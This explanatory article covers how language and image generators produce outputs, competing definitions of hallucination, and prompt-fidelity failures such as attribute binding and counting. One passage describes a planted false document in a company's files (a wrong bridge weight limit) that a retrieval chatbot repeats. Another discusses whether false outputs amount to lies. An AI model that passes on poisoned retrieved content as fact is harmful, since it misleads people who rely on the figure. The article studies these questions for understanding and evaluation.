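# Hallucination in generative models: prompt mismatch, plausible errors and deliberately induced outputs

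## How language and image generators produce an output

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video after training on a large collection of examples. A hallucination is an output whose content is presented as fitting some reference (the facts of the world, a source document, the user's request) when it does not. For example, a chatbot may cite a court ruling that no court issued, or an image generator may draw a hand with six fingers. Both errors can occur even when the software works exactly as designed.

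Two designs account for most current systems, as Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Language models write text one small piece at a time, and diffusion models turn random noise into a picture, a sound or a video. (An older design, the generative adversarial network, trains a generator against a second network that judges its outputs.)

### Text, one token at a time

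A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. Their example model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. If the software picks "all", it adds the word to the phrase and runs the model again, which now gives "the" .77, "your" .17, "our" .04 and "of" .02. The software repeats this process until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has a probability of .44 × .77, or about .34.

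A language model uses this same loop to generate all its text, including answers to questions. It produces answers because answers tend to follow questions in the training text. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next token, and "Darwin" is a probable token after that.

The model outputs a list of probabilities, and separate software picks a token from it. Most systems do this by sampling, which Aboulalaâ compares to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. Each token has a piece of the line as long as its probability, and the dart lands at a random point. "All" comes up 44% of the time. This is why the same prompt can give different answers. Every later list depends on the tokens already picked, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer. If the leading candidate had a probability of .44 at every step, sampling would pick it ten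 times in a row about once in 3,700 tries.

Instead of sampling a token at random, software can always choose the most probable one, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the randomness, but it tends to produce flat text that gets stuck in loops, and choosing the most probable token at each step does not guarantee the most probable passage overall.

Temperature is a setting that moves between these behaviours. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Applied to the example above, this gives:

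| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | .58 | .44 | .35 |
| the | .33 | .33 | .30 |
| your | .07 | .15 | .20 |
| that | .02 | .08 | .15 |

As the temperature T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and a very high T makes all tokens nearly equally likely. No temperature above zero removes the unlikely tokens. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the answer builds on it. Most systems therefore also discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. According to Aboulalaâ, the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to a temperature of 1.0, DeepSeek reports 0.6 for its web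 product, and several frontier models no longer let users change these settings.

The right setting depends on what the text is for. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that plain random sampling is the correct rule if the goal is text that mimics the true distribution and the model's probabilities are accurate. For other goals, such as getting an entire sequence exactly right, no efficient rule is best in every case, and looking up information and creative writing call for conflicting rules.

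Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, tested the settings on a small version of Meta's Llama 3. They asked it which river flows through Braunschweig, Germany (the correct answer is the Oker). With loose settings the output was "Ocker", a misspelling. When they discarded every token with a probability below 6%, the output was the Oste, a real river that does not flow through Braunschweig. At a cut-off of 15% it was the Oder, followed by a clause denying that the Oder flows through Braunschweig. The denial was possible because the wrong answer had become part of the input for the words after it. They read the last output as a trend towards truthfulness. That reading seems generous, because they print only one answer per setting, which cannot separate the effect of the setting from chance, and the loosest setting arguably came closest.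 The example does show that a stricter cut-off can replace one wrong answer with another.

The same group built a driving-video generator that predicts pieces of images much as a language model predicts words. It needed some randomness to produce a usable video, because when it always took the most probable piece, the video froze after four frames. When it could choose from 500 candidates at each step, the video showed a pedestrian leading a horse across the road and mounting it in the middle of the crossing.

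### Images, out of noise

A diffusion model learns from pictures that its developers have spoiled on purpose. To a computer, a colour picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels is a list of about 3.1 million numbers. During training, software adds a little random noise to every number, then a little more, often over a thousand steps, until no trace of the picture remains. The noise follows a bell curve, and doses of that kind add up neatly, so the software can jump straight to any noise level with one formula:

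x_t = √ā · x_0 + √(1 − ā) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean picture, x_t is the noisy picture at step t, and ε is the random noise. The number ā falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the steps and sets how much of the original remains.

The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise, ε. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between its prediction and the noise that the software added. For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.8 and the noise is −0.4 at a step where ā is 0.25, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 × 0.4, or about 0.05. The noise has lowered the pixel's value, so raising it again makes the picture more probable.

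The score function gives that direction for any noisy image, meaning the change that would make the image more probable. In the formula above, the score is the noise with its sign reversed, divided by √(1 − ā), which for this pixel is about +0.46. A network that predicts noise has therefore also learned the score function, up to a known factor. However, the network receives only the noisy image, and many different clean images could have led to it, so the prediction that minimises the training error is an average over all of them.

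Generation runs the process backwards, starting from a frame of pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the frame, and the software removes a small part of it and usually adds a little fresh noise. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, much as random word choice varies the output of a text generator. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) explains that with the exact score function, this procedure would produce images in the same proportions as the source of the training data. A trained network only approximates that function, which can introduce errors. Some systems, including Stable Diffusion, save a great deal of computation by working on a compressed version of the picture, which another network then expands.

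To tie the picture to a request, a text encoder (a separate network, such as OpenAI's CLIP) turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the denoising network receives at every step. Developers train the denoising network on pictures paired with captions, using the same noise-prediction task. Mistakes can arise if the encoder gives two different requests nearly the same numbers, because the denoising network then has little information to distinguish them. They can also arise if training captions leave out much of what the pictures show, because the network then learns only a loose connection between words and images.

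Even with good captions the connection tends to be weak, so most systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. At each step the software runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = empty + s × (prompted − empty)

Suppose that for one pixel the network predicts noise of 0.10 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the real one. A guidance scale s of 1 gives 0.30, the same as the prediction with the real prompt. A scale of 5 gives 0.10 + 5 × 0.20 = 1.10, well above both predictions. Higher scales produce pictures that match the prompt better but vary less. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the effect as roughly like sampling from a sharpened distribution, in which the most typical pictures for a prompt displace the rare ones. Large scales can also exaggerate colour saturation and visual artifacts,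 according to *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026).

### From pretraining to product

Developers take several steps to turn a bare next-token predictor into a chatbot. They first pretrain the model by running it over an enormous body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B) and adjusting it to predict each next token. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the example above, the penalty is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". Only the text determines the penalty, so its mistakes and omissions affect training as much as its facts do.

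Developers then continue training on smaller, chosen material. In instruction tuning, this material consists of questions and commands with suitable responses. A further round often uses a reward, a number for how good a response is, which commonly comes from human preferences. In the ideal result, given by Aboulalaâ, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier version. For example, if two responses start at 50% each and one earns a reward higher by 1, with β at 0.5, training moves them to about 88% and 12%. If people preferred the first response because it sounded more confident, the model has shifted heavily towards it with no new evidence that it is correct. The reward can also come from checking responses against a known answer, which does push the model towards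 the truth, at least on questions where someone has the answer.

Companies that build products on a model usually place a system prompt, a block of instructions, before the user's text. In a minimal example from Jurafsky and Martin, the software joins the system prompt "You are a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. Answer concisely and correctly." to a question about the capital of France before the model runs. Many products also search the web or a company's files and add the passages they find to the same input. The model then computes its probabilities from all the tokens in this combined input. An outdated document or a badly worded instruction can therefore change the answer, and a user who sees only the question and the reply cannot tell that it did.

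### Probable and true

Suppose that 1,000 passages in a body of training text contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and that 700 continue with "Canberra" and 300 with "Sydney". The training distribution is the probability distribution from which such passages are assumed to be drawn. The best estimate from this sample is .70 for "Canberra" and .30 for "Sydney", and a well-fitted model will assign probabilities close to these. The model must also give some probability to sentences that nobody has written yet, including false ones, because copying the sample would give zero probability to every sentence missing from it.

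The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than negligible probability. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) built a set of pictures that each contain one, two or three copies of a single shape, either a triangle, a square or a pentagon. That allows nine combinations of shape and number. If all nine are equally common, each has a probability of 1/9. A picture with a triangle beside a pentagon has a probability of 0, so it is outside the support even if a model draws it cleanly. The boundary is less clear for text, because the formula that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. Even nonsense has a small probability, so someone has to decide what counts as negligible.

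A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the outcomes occur. If it gives 70% to an outcome on 100 occasions and the outcome occurs on about 70 of them, it is calibrated at that level. If the outcome occurs on only 50, the model is overconfident. Pretraining pushes towards calibration because the logarithmic penalty is lowest on average when the stated probabilities match the real frequencies. But these are probabilities that a certain token comes next in the text. Aboulalaâ stresses that this is different from the probability that a statement is true, and that good calibration on tokens implies nothing about calibration on facts. He adds that training on rewards tends to worsen even calibration on tokens, since it concentrates probability on preferred responses without a matching gain in accuracy.

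The two events coincide very often. Much written text is accurate, and a model that predicts it well will complete "the square root of 4 is" with "2". In the Australian example, however, a perfectly calibrated model that samples at a temperature of 1 will name Sydney in three answers out of ten. Greedy decoding would return Canberra every time, but only because most of the passages were right, and it would always return Sydney if 700 of them had contained "Sydney".

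## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers first used the word "hallucination" in computing for invented detail that they wanted. Mjolsness (1986) put it in the title of his doctoral thesis, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, and the word later became standard in work on sharpening small pictures. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, described software that enlarged frontal photographs of faces four to eight times in each direction. At eight times, the input supplies one pixel for every 64 in the result. The software inferred the rest from patterns it had learned about faces in general, and Baker and Kanade wrote that these pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". The enlarged picture was sharper, but it did not necessarily match the person's real face.

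"Hallucination" came to mean an error in tasks where software has to report what is there. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025), researchers on image captioning and object detection used the word for objects that the software reported but the picture did not contain. Language researchers adopted it later. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy wrote that his language model had "hallucinated" a citation link, and translation researchers soon used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence.

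*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the meaning of the term then changed. Researchers on summarisation counted anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As language models began to answer questions without a source document, researchers extended "source" to include databases and general knowledge. In a 2021 warning about its chatbot BlenderBot 2, Meta defined hallucinations without mentioning a source at all, as "confident statements that are not true".

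Research on summarisation introduced a distinction, still in use, between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source but may be true. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news article in which a company called TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A summary claiming that TechCorp beat expectations would contain an intrinsic hallucination. A claim that TechCorp has 9,000 employees would be extrinsic if the article gave no number. The usage has since drifted, and HalluLens, a set of tests from 2025, measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data instead.

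### The definition of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues argue that all these uses share one structure and differ only in parts that people tend to leave unstated. These parts are easy to see in chess, one of their examples.

The reference world, W, determines what is true. W = (S, H, R), where S is a set of possible states, H is a set of possible histories, and R is a set of rules for which combinations of the two are allowed. In chess, these are the positions, the moves that led to them and the rules. The view, V, selects the part of the world that is relevant to an input x. In the worked examples, it amounts to what the model can see. A tester might show the model the whole board, the board and the list of moves, or only a written commentary. The conflict policy, P, determines which source has priority when sources conflict. Given W and P, a truth function T(x, c) labels each claim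 c as true, false or unknown.

The last part is C(y), the set of separate claims that a user can observe in the output y. The output is a hallucination relative to W and P if and only if at least one claim c in C(y) has T(x, c) = false. For example, "White can capture Black's queen in one move" is a hallucination if a pawn blocks the way.

An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim, so long answers are more likely to count than short ones. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has about a 10% chance of counting as a hallucination, and an answer with a hundred has about a 63% chance. Two models with the same accuracy per claim can therefore have very different hallucination rates if one gives longer answers.

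Under this definition, a model can hallucinate even when its view is empty. For example, someone asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023, and a model with no document to consult answers Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer is a hallucination. The conflict policy matters most when the request contains a mistake. Liu and colleagues describe a software agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) that is told to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, but the agent reports that it will click "Submit". Their policy gives the page priority over the instruction, so the claim that a "Submit" button exists is false.

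Their opening example shows how much depends on the reference. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and the question of where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Whether this is a hallucination depends on what has authority:

| Answer | The passage has authority | Real-world facts have authority |
|---|---|---|
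| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | True | False |
| Holmes is fictional and has no real address | Contains a false claim | True |

Suppose a model is given a passage that includes Sherlock Holmes's address, and it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. Judged against the passage, the claim that he has no address is false, and the claim that he is fictional cannot be verified because the passage does not mention it. Judged against real-world facts, both claims are true. Whether the reply counts as a hallucination therefore depends on the reference, so a claim such as "our method reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little until its author names the reference.

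One of the definition's two weaknesses is that its description and its formal test disagree about whether the model's beliefs matter. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate world modelling, meaning that the model's internal picture of the world is wrong. They say they intend to exclude errors of incentive, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. However, their formal test covers only claims in the output, so a confident false answer counts as a hallucination whatever happened inside the model. They also write elsewhere that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate through overconfidence. The formal test seems the better guide, since anyone can apply it without first settling what the model "believes".

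The other weakness is that a claim labelled "unknown" never counts as a hallucination. In one of their examples, a model gives a population of two million for Freedonia, the fictional country in the film *Duck Soup*. The reference contains no population, so this claim is unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination only because of the model's other claims. This is hard to reconcile with the promise to absorb earlier definitions, because extrinsic hallucinations are exactly the statements that a source neither confirms nor refutes. An evaluator can fix this by adding a rule that anything missing from the source counts as false, but then the classification depends on the added rule rather than on the definition itself.

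Whether hedged statements count also has to be decided separately. "X is likely true" falls outside the definition, but "X is 70% likely to be true" falls within it because someone could check the figure.

### Three other definitions

Work on diffusion models often defines hallucination relative to the training distribution. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for generated samples that lie outside the support of that distribution, such as a triangle beside a pentagon when every training picture contains a single shape. This definition requires no prompt and no judgement about what a picture implies. A program can apply it to an artificial dataset whose support is known exactly, but nobody knows the support of all real photographs. A picture inside the support can also be wrong. If a user asks for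 three apples and receives a flawless photograph of two, the photograph is not a hallucination under this definition.

*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or does not support. This works well for captions, which should describe only what the picture shows, but badly for image generation. The prompt "a cat on a sofa" does not specify the sofa's colour, yet the picture must give it one, so nearly every generated picture would count as hallucinated.

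Their actual procedure avoids this result. For generated images, the software splits the prompt into claims and checks whether the picture satisfies each one, so it finds missing or altered content but does not look for additions. In their benchmark of 10,000 samples, 48.1% of the outputs in generation tasks contained a hallucination. Under the written definition, the figure would presumably be close to 100%. They also dropped about 24% of the initial samples because three annotators could not agree, which suggests that borderline cases are common and that the benchmark underrepresents them.

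In their survey, Chen and colleagues define a hallucination as any inconsistency with the input or with established world knowledge. They call conflicts with the input faithfulness hallucinations, such as pears in place of the peaches that the prompt requested. Conflicts with world knowledge are factuality hallucinations, such as a laser beam that doesn't bend as physics requires when it passes through glass. This definition is broader than the other two, but it has no rule for whether the input or world knowledge takes priority when they conflict. If a user asks for something that contradicts world knowledge, any picture the model produces will be inconsistent with one of them.

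### Five hard cases

These differences have little effect on ordinary errors. A chatbot that names the wrong Nobel laureate is wrong by any standard that includes factual accuracy. The differences matter in cases like those below, where each column applies one definition as originally worded.

| Case | Outside the support | Input does not support it | Conflicts with input or world knowledge | False under a stated reference and policy |
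|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true statement missing from the source | No clear verdict for text | Yes | No | Unknown, so no |
| A six-fingered hand that the user requested | Depends on the comparison set | No | Yes, read literally | No, if the request has priority |
| A harmless detail that nobody requested | No | Yes | No | No |
| A novel's invented city | No clear verdict for text | Yes | Unclear | No, within the story |
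| A falsehood copied from a planted document | No clear verdict for text | No | Yes | Depends on the policy |

A caption for a photograph of the Eiffel Tower might add, correctly, that the tower dates from 1889, even though nothing in the photograph supports the date. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, told their annotators to mark factual claims of this kind as hallucinations and to leave hedged phrases such as "it looks like" unmarked. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, count unsupported information as hallucination only where the task demands strict adherence to the source, and not where the user wants new information. Judging by the task seems right, because a tourist who asks about the photograph probably wants the date, while a lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs to know that everything in it came from the witness.

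When a user requests a hand with six fingers, whether the output counts as a hallucination depends on which images it is compared with. Six-fingered hands are rare among all pictures of hands, so a strict threshold would put one outside the support, but they are normal among pictures that fit the caption "a hand with six fingers". If the model draws five fingers instead, the result is typical of hands in general but wrong for this user. The definition of Chen and colleagues doesn't resolve the case, because five fingers conflict with the prompt and six conflict with common knowledge about hands (itself only a generalisation, since some people are born with six). If the prompt takes priority, the five-fingered hand is the hallucination.

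Suppose a user asks for "a dog on a beach" and the picture also contains a lighthouse. The prompt left the background open, so the lighthouse isn't an error. It would be one if the user had asked for an empty beach, or if the software were restoring a blurred photograph of a real beach with no lighthouse, since a restoration is judged against the real scene. Context also matters for Baker and Kanade's extra pixels. A plausible but invented mole on someone's cheek does little harm in a family portrait, but it is false evidence in a picture that police use to identify a suspect.

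A literal check against world knowledge would flag an invented city in a novel as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues avoid this by excluding creative fiction from their category of fabricated facts. They do count contradictions within an output, so a city that stands on a river in chapter one and in a waterless desert in chapter five would be a hallucination if nothing in the plot explains the change. Liu and colleagues could reach the same conclusion by treating the story so far as the reference world. If a chatbot recommended a hotel in the same city to someone planning a holiday, the reference would be the real world, so the recommendation would be false.

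The definitions differ most on planted documents. Suppose someone adds a false page to a company's files, giving a bridge's weight limit as 40 tonnes when the real limit is 20, and a chatbot that searches those files repeats the figure. The output is not a hallucination under Yang and colleagues' definition, because it agrees with its input, but it is one under the survey's definition, because it contradicts the facts. Liu and colleagues' definition allows either verdict. In their example of a model that answers from retrieved documents, the documents override the model's memory, and one rule of the reference world is that retrieved documents are correct. The planted page breaks that rule, but any test that keeps the rule will score the 40-tonne answer as true. Liu and colleagues list tests with partly corrupted sources as future work.

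If we define a hallucination as an output that doesn't match a reference, we can settle these cases only if someone names the reference. The bridge answer matches the document but not the actual bridge. An engineer repairing the system needs to know that the model copied its source correctly, and a truck driver needs to know that the figure is wrong.

### Inventions that someone wanted

The older, more favourable sense of the word has survived. In 2015 Google released DeepDream, a program built on a network trained to recognise objects. The program keeps the network fixed and changes a picture in small steps to raise the network's score for a chosen pattern, such as an animal. It can then feed the altered picture back in and repeat the process until animals fill a photograph of clouds. These pictures lie far outside the support of the distribution of ordinary photographs, but viewers don't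 take them for a record of the sky, and the users wanted them to look strange.

Anishchenko and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, applied a similar idea to proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. They began with random chains and used a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The predictions for random chains were blurry, showing no clear shape. Their software repeatedly changed each chain, favouring changes that sharpened the predicted shape, until the network predicted a definite fold for a sequence unlike any in nature.

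They then tried to produce 129 of the invented sequences in bacteria, and 27 gave well-behaved proteins whose measurements were consistent with the predicted shapes. They worked out the detailed structures of three, and all three closely matched the predictions. *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to proteins that join into rings and other symmetric groups, and its seven crystal structures were also very close to the designs.

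The prediction that a protein sequence will fold into a given shape can be false, but a new protein is not false merely because it does not occur in nature. The predictions held up for the three proteins with known structures. Most of the others remained unconfirmed, in some cases perhaps because the protein was hard to produce rather than because the prediction was wrong. The network therefore "hallucinated" all 129 sequences in the older sense of inventing them, but only those with wrong predictions would count as hallucinations in the modern sense. When the Nobel committee honoured the biochemist David Baker for designing proteins, it avoided the word "hallucination" and wrote of "imaginative protein creation".

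An invention can still be a hallucination when somebody wants it, judging by the datasets that researchers build to test detectors. These datasets include deliberate errors, which still misdescribe a picture or get facts wrong. Mickus and colleagues had people write answers about pictures with deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong number of objects, and used them as examples of hallucination alongside 18,400 answers from models. Annotators agreed with one another more often on the human-written examples than on the randomly selected model outputs. Xu and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to insert errors of specified types into correct answers, producing about 90,000 examples.

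Prompt mismatches and plausible errors differ from the animals in DeepDream images because they are presented as fitting something, such as a prompt or the facts. This depends partly on how people use an output, so they can't always classify it just by looking at it. For example, the same altered photograph is art in a gallery but a false record in a weather archive.

Producing a particular type of error on request also proved difficult. Xu and colleagues used a second round of automatic checks to discard unsuitable examples, then had two human annotators inspect a sample of the rest. Only about two-thirds of the sample met the definition of the intended type and the other criteria. GPT-4o's mistakes may explain some of the failures, but the result also suggests that fine distinctions between types are hard to apply consistently.

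### Confabulation, bullshit and lies

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". In psychology, it means an experience that resembles perception but occurs without an external stimulus. Chen and colleagues regard their technical definition as consistent with this, but the resemblance is weak, because a language model that gives the wrong capital of Australia has not perceived anything. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the word makes software sound human and presents plain errors as quirks. Each proposed replacement carries its own assumptions about what the model knows or is trying to do.

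In the study of memory, "confabulation" means filling a gap in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive. The journalist Benj Edwards recommended the word in 2023 because it conveys both the gap-filling and the lack of dishonesty. It suits a chatbot that invents a book title for an obscure author much better than it suits the TechCorp summary, where the correct information was in the prompt and there was no gap to fill. Shaw's objection still applies, because confabulation is also a diagnosis borrowed from human patients.

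Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, prefer the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to "hallucination". Frankfurt describes a bullshitter as someone who does not care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs", so that even a correct answer is correct by accident.

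This is a fair description of pretraining, but less so of a finished chatbot, because later training can reward correct answers. In 2025 Anthropic also reported that its model Claude has internal circuits that make it decline questions by default and switch off when it has enough information to answer. Claude invented some answers when a familiar name switched these circuits off by mistake. Such a mechanism is still far from caring about truth, but it makes "indifferent" an incomplete description and means that correct answers are not mere accidents. A more basic objection is that indifference is an attitude, so applying the term to software raises the same question about minds as the word it is meant to replace.

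Calling a false output a "lie" makes the strongest assumption, because a liar believes that a statement is false and says it in order to deceive. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and the probe is sometimes more accurate than the model's own answer. This could mean that the model confidently holds a correct answer and fails to give it, but *Cognitive Dissonance* (Kevin Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that the probes were often more accurate only because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers. A false output is therefore weak evidence of a lie. Anyone who uses the word needs separate evidence about what information the model had and what its training or instructions led it to do with that information.

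The choice of word can also affect who takes the blame. The researchers Förster and Skop argue that technology companies use talk of hallucination to deflect responsibility for false outputs. Air Canada went further after its support chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. It could do so by comparing the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy, without deciding whether the chatbot had lied, confabulated or been indifferent to the truth.

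Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have proposed "undesirable output", which avoids psychological language. The phrase is less precise, because it also covers rude replies and copied poems but excludes the errors that Mickus and colleagues requested from their writers, which were wanted. Liu and colleagues consider "hallucination" too entrenched to replace and would rather make people state the reference. Doing so tells readers what an evaluator compared the output with, but the analogy with human perception remains just as misleading.

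## Outputs that do not match what the prompt asked for

A picture can fail to match a request for three reasons. The user's words may not express what the user wants, other software may change those words before they reach the generator, or the generator may draw something other than what its final prompt describes. Only the last is clearly the generator's error, but a user who sees just the request and the picture usually can't tell which occurred.

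An image can match the words of a prompt but not the prompt intent (what the user wanted). For example, someone who wants a baseball bat might type "a bat on a table" and get the animal. Other prompts are so open-ended that no picture could clearly fail to match them. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt from an older test that describes the rich, complex flavours of an aged wine.

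The prompt can also change before it reaches the image model, because many image products first have a language model expand it into a longer description. This often helps. GenEval, a test from 2023, uses simple prompts such as "a photo of a backpack". When Kamath and colleagues had people judge the results, the open model FLUX.1-dev satisfied 73.1% of the plain prompts and 95.3% of the rewritten ones. But the rewriter may follow something other than the user's request. *Lens* (2026) gave its rewriter both the GenEval prompt and its metadata, which lists the objects, counts and colours that the test requires, and instructed it to follow the metadata if the two differed. A high score then shows that the images match the test's requirements, but not necessarily the wording of the prompt.

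Long prompts can also be cut short. CLIP, a text encoder in several popular generators, processes only the first 77 tokens. In the rewritten GenEval prompts, the missing text was mostly about style, but a user who puts the main instruction at the end of a long prompt could lose it.

### A brown dog and a black cat

An image generator given the prompt "a brown dog and a black cat" may produce a black dog and a brown cat, even if it can draw both animals and both colours. The two descriptions contain the same words, so the generator has to track which colour belongs to which animal. Researchers call this attribute binding. It can fail in the text encoder, in the part of the network that connects words to regions of the picture, or in guidance.

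CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions within large batches. If only one caption in a batch mentions both a dog and a cat, the nouns alone are enough to identify it, so training does little to make the encoder record which animal is brown. CLIP also processes text from left to right. In "a brown dog and a black cat", its numbers for "brown" therefore contain nothing about the dog, which comes later, while its numbers for "cat" can include information from both "brown" and "black". Newer generators often use a full language model as the encoder, which probably preserves more of the sentence's structure.

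The denoising network then uses a step called cross-attention. For each small patch of the picture, it computes a score for how relevant each token is, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The patch receives a mixture of the tokens' information in those proportions. In a patch where a dog is forming, the scores might be 2 for "dog", 1 for "brown", 1 for "black" and 0 for "cat" (the numbers are invented). The weights are then .53, .20, .20 and .07, so the patch gets as much black as brown. If the encoder had linked "brown" to the dog, the scores might be 2 each for "dog" and "brown" and 0 for the others, giving "brown" a weight of .44 and "black" only .06. The formula itself does not pair an adjective with its noun. When the two colours have equal weights, the dog's colour depends on the starting noise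 and on which colours were common among the dogs in the training pictures.

Guidance then amplifies whatever difference the prompt made. If the prompt shifts this patch slightly towards black, a high guidance scale makes the dog clearly black. It would amplify a shift towards the correct colour by the same factor, so higher guidance makes colours more definite but no more likely to be right.

According to Triaridis and colleagues, a fixed target can also cause errors when the starting noise suits a different picture. Guidance then has to make large corrections, and larger corrections have larger errors, so the picture may overshoot or undershoot the target. Their evidence comes from pictures with a single class label, so it only suggests what happens when a prompt asks for two animals. Starting noise that favours one large shape could plausibly produce a dog with no cat, or a blend of the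 two.

Scores by category show how much of the problem is binding. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that its model scored .92 on GenEval prompts with one coloured object and .71 on prompts with two objects in two colours. If the model had a 92% chance of getting each object right independently, it would get both right about 85% of the time, so something beyond ordinary colour errors seems to be going wrong. Qwen-Image scored .88 and .77, and .88 squared is about .77, so by this rough calculation it has no separate binding problem.

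### Counts, absences and positions

One of the prompts from Kamath and colleagues describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. The network can colour each flamingo separately, but "seven" describes the whole group, so the network has to coordinate distant patches to get the count right. It has no explicit step that counts the birds as they form, and the starting noise may already favour six or nine shapes. Captions help little, because people tend to write "a flock of flamingos" once there are more than a few.

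Negation fails for a different reason. Captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so a model sees few examples of streets captioned "with no cars", and the word "cars" nearly always accompanies cars. The weights in cross-attention are never negative, so the token "no" can't subtract the cars. It can only help if the encoder has already changed the numbers for "cars" to reflect it. Many generators get around this with a separate box for a negative prompt, whose prediction takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

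guided prediction = negative + s × (prompted − negative)

With "cars" in the negative prompt box and a guidance scale above 1, each step moves the picture away from "cars". But the user has to know about the box, or a prompt rewriter has to move the words there.

Spatial relations combine these difficulties. "A dog to the left of a cat" and "a cat to the left of a dog" again contain the same words, and each animal is on the left or right only in relation to the other. Captions seldom mention left and right, and the words may refer to the viewer's left or the subject's. On the GenEval benchmark, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored .34 for position and FLUX.1-dev scored .22. Nucleus-Image reached .85 in 2026, so the weakness is not inherent in generating pictures from noise.

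### Measuring prompt fidelity

GenEval relies on an object detector, a network that finds and labels objects. It counts the detected objects, uses CLIP to classify their colours, and checks their positions by comparing the coordinates of the boxes around them. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but the coordinate rule can reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap too much. The detector was also trained on an older collection of photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. It labelled a clean table generated by a 2025 model as a bench.

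Such errors matter more as generators improve. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgements and compared them with GenEval's scores. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, scored 44.8% on GenEval and 42.5% with people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% and 93.1%, a difference of 17.7 points. Papers often report gains of two or three points on this test, far less than that error. *EPIC* (2026) describes similar disagreements in counting, colour and position when a newer model rechecked pictures that the detector had marked as wrong.

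Question-answering checks replace the detector with a model that answers questions about pictures. *TIFA* (2023), an early version, came with 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. Generators of the time were good at common objects and colours but struggled with several objects at once and with spatial relations. For the brown dog and the black cat, the questions might be whether there is a dog, whether there is a cat, whether the dog is brown and whether the cat is black. Kamath and colleagues' version, Soft-TIFA, combines the probabilities that the question-answering model gives to the right answers. If the image swaps the colours, these might be .99, .99, .05 and .05. Their ordinary average is .52, which gives credit for the half that is right. Their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is .22, which better reflects whether the image matches the whole prompt.

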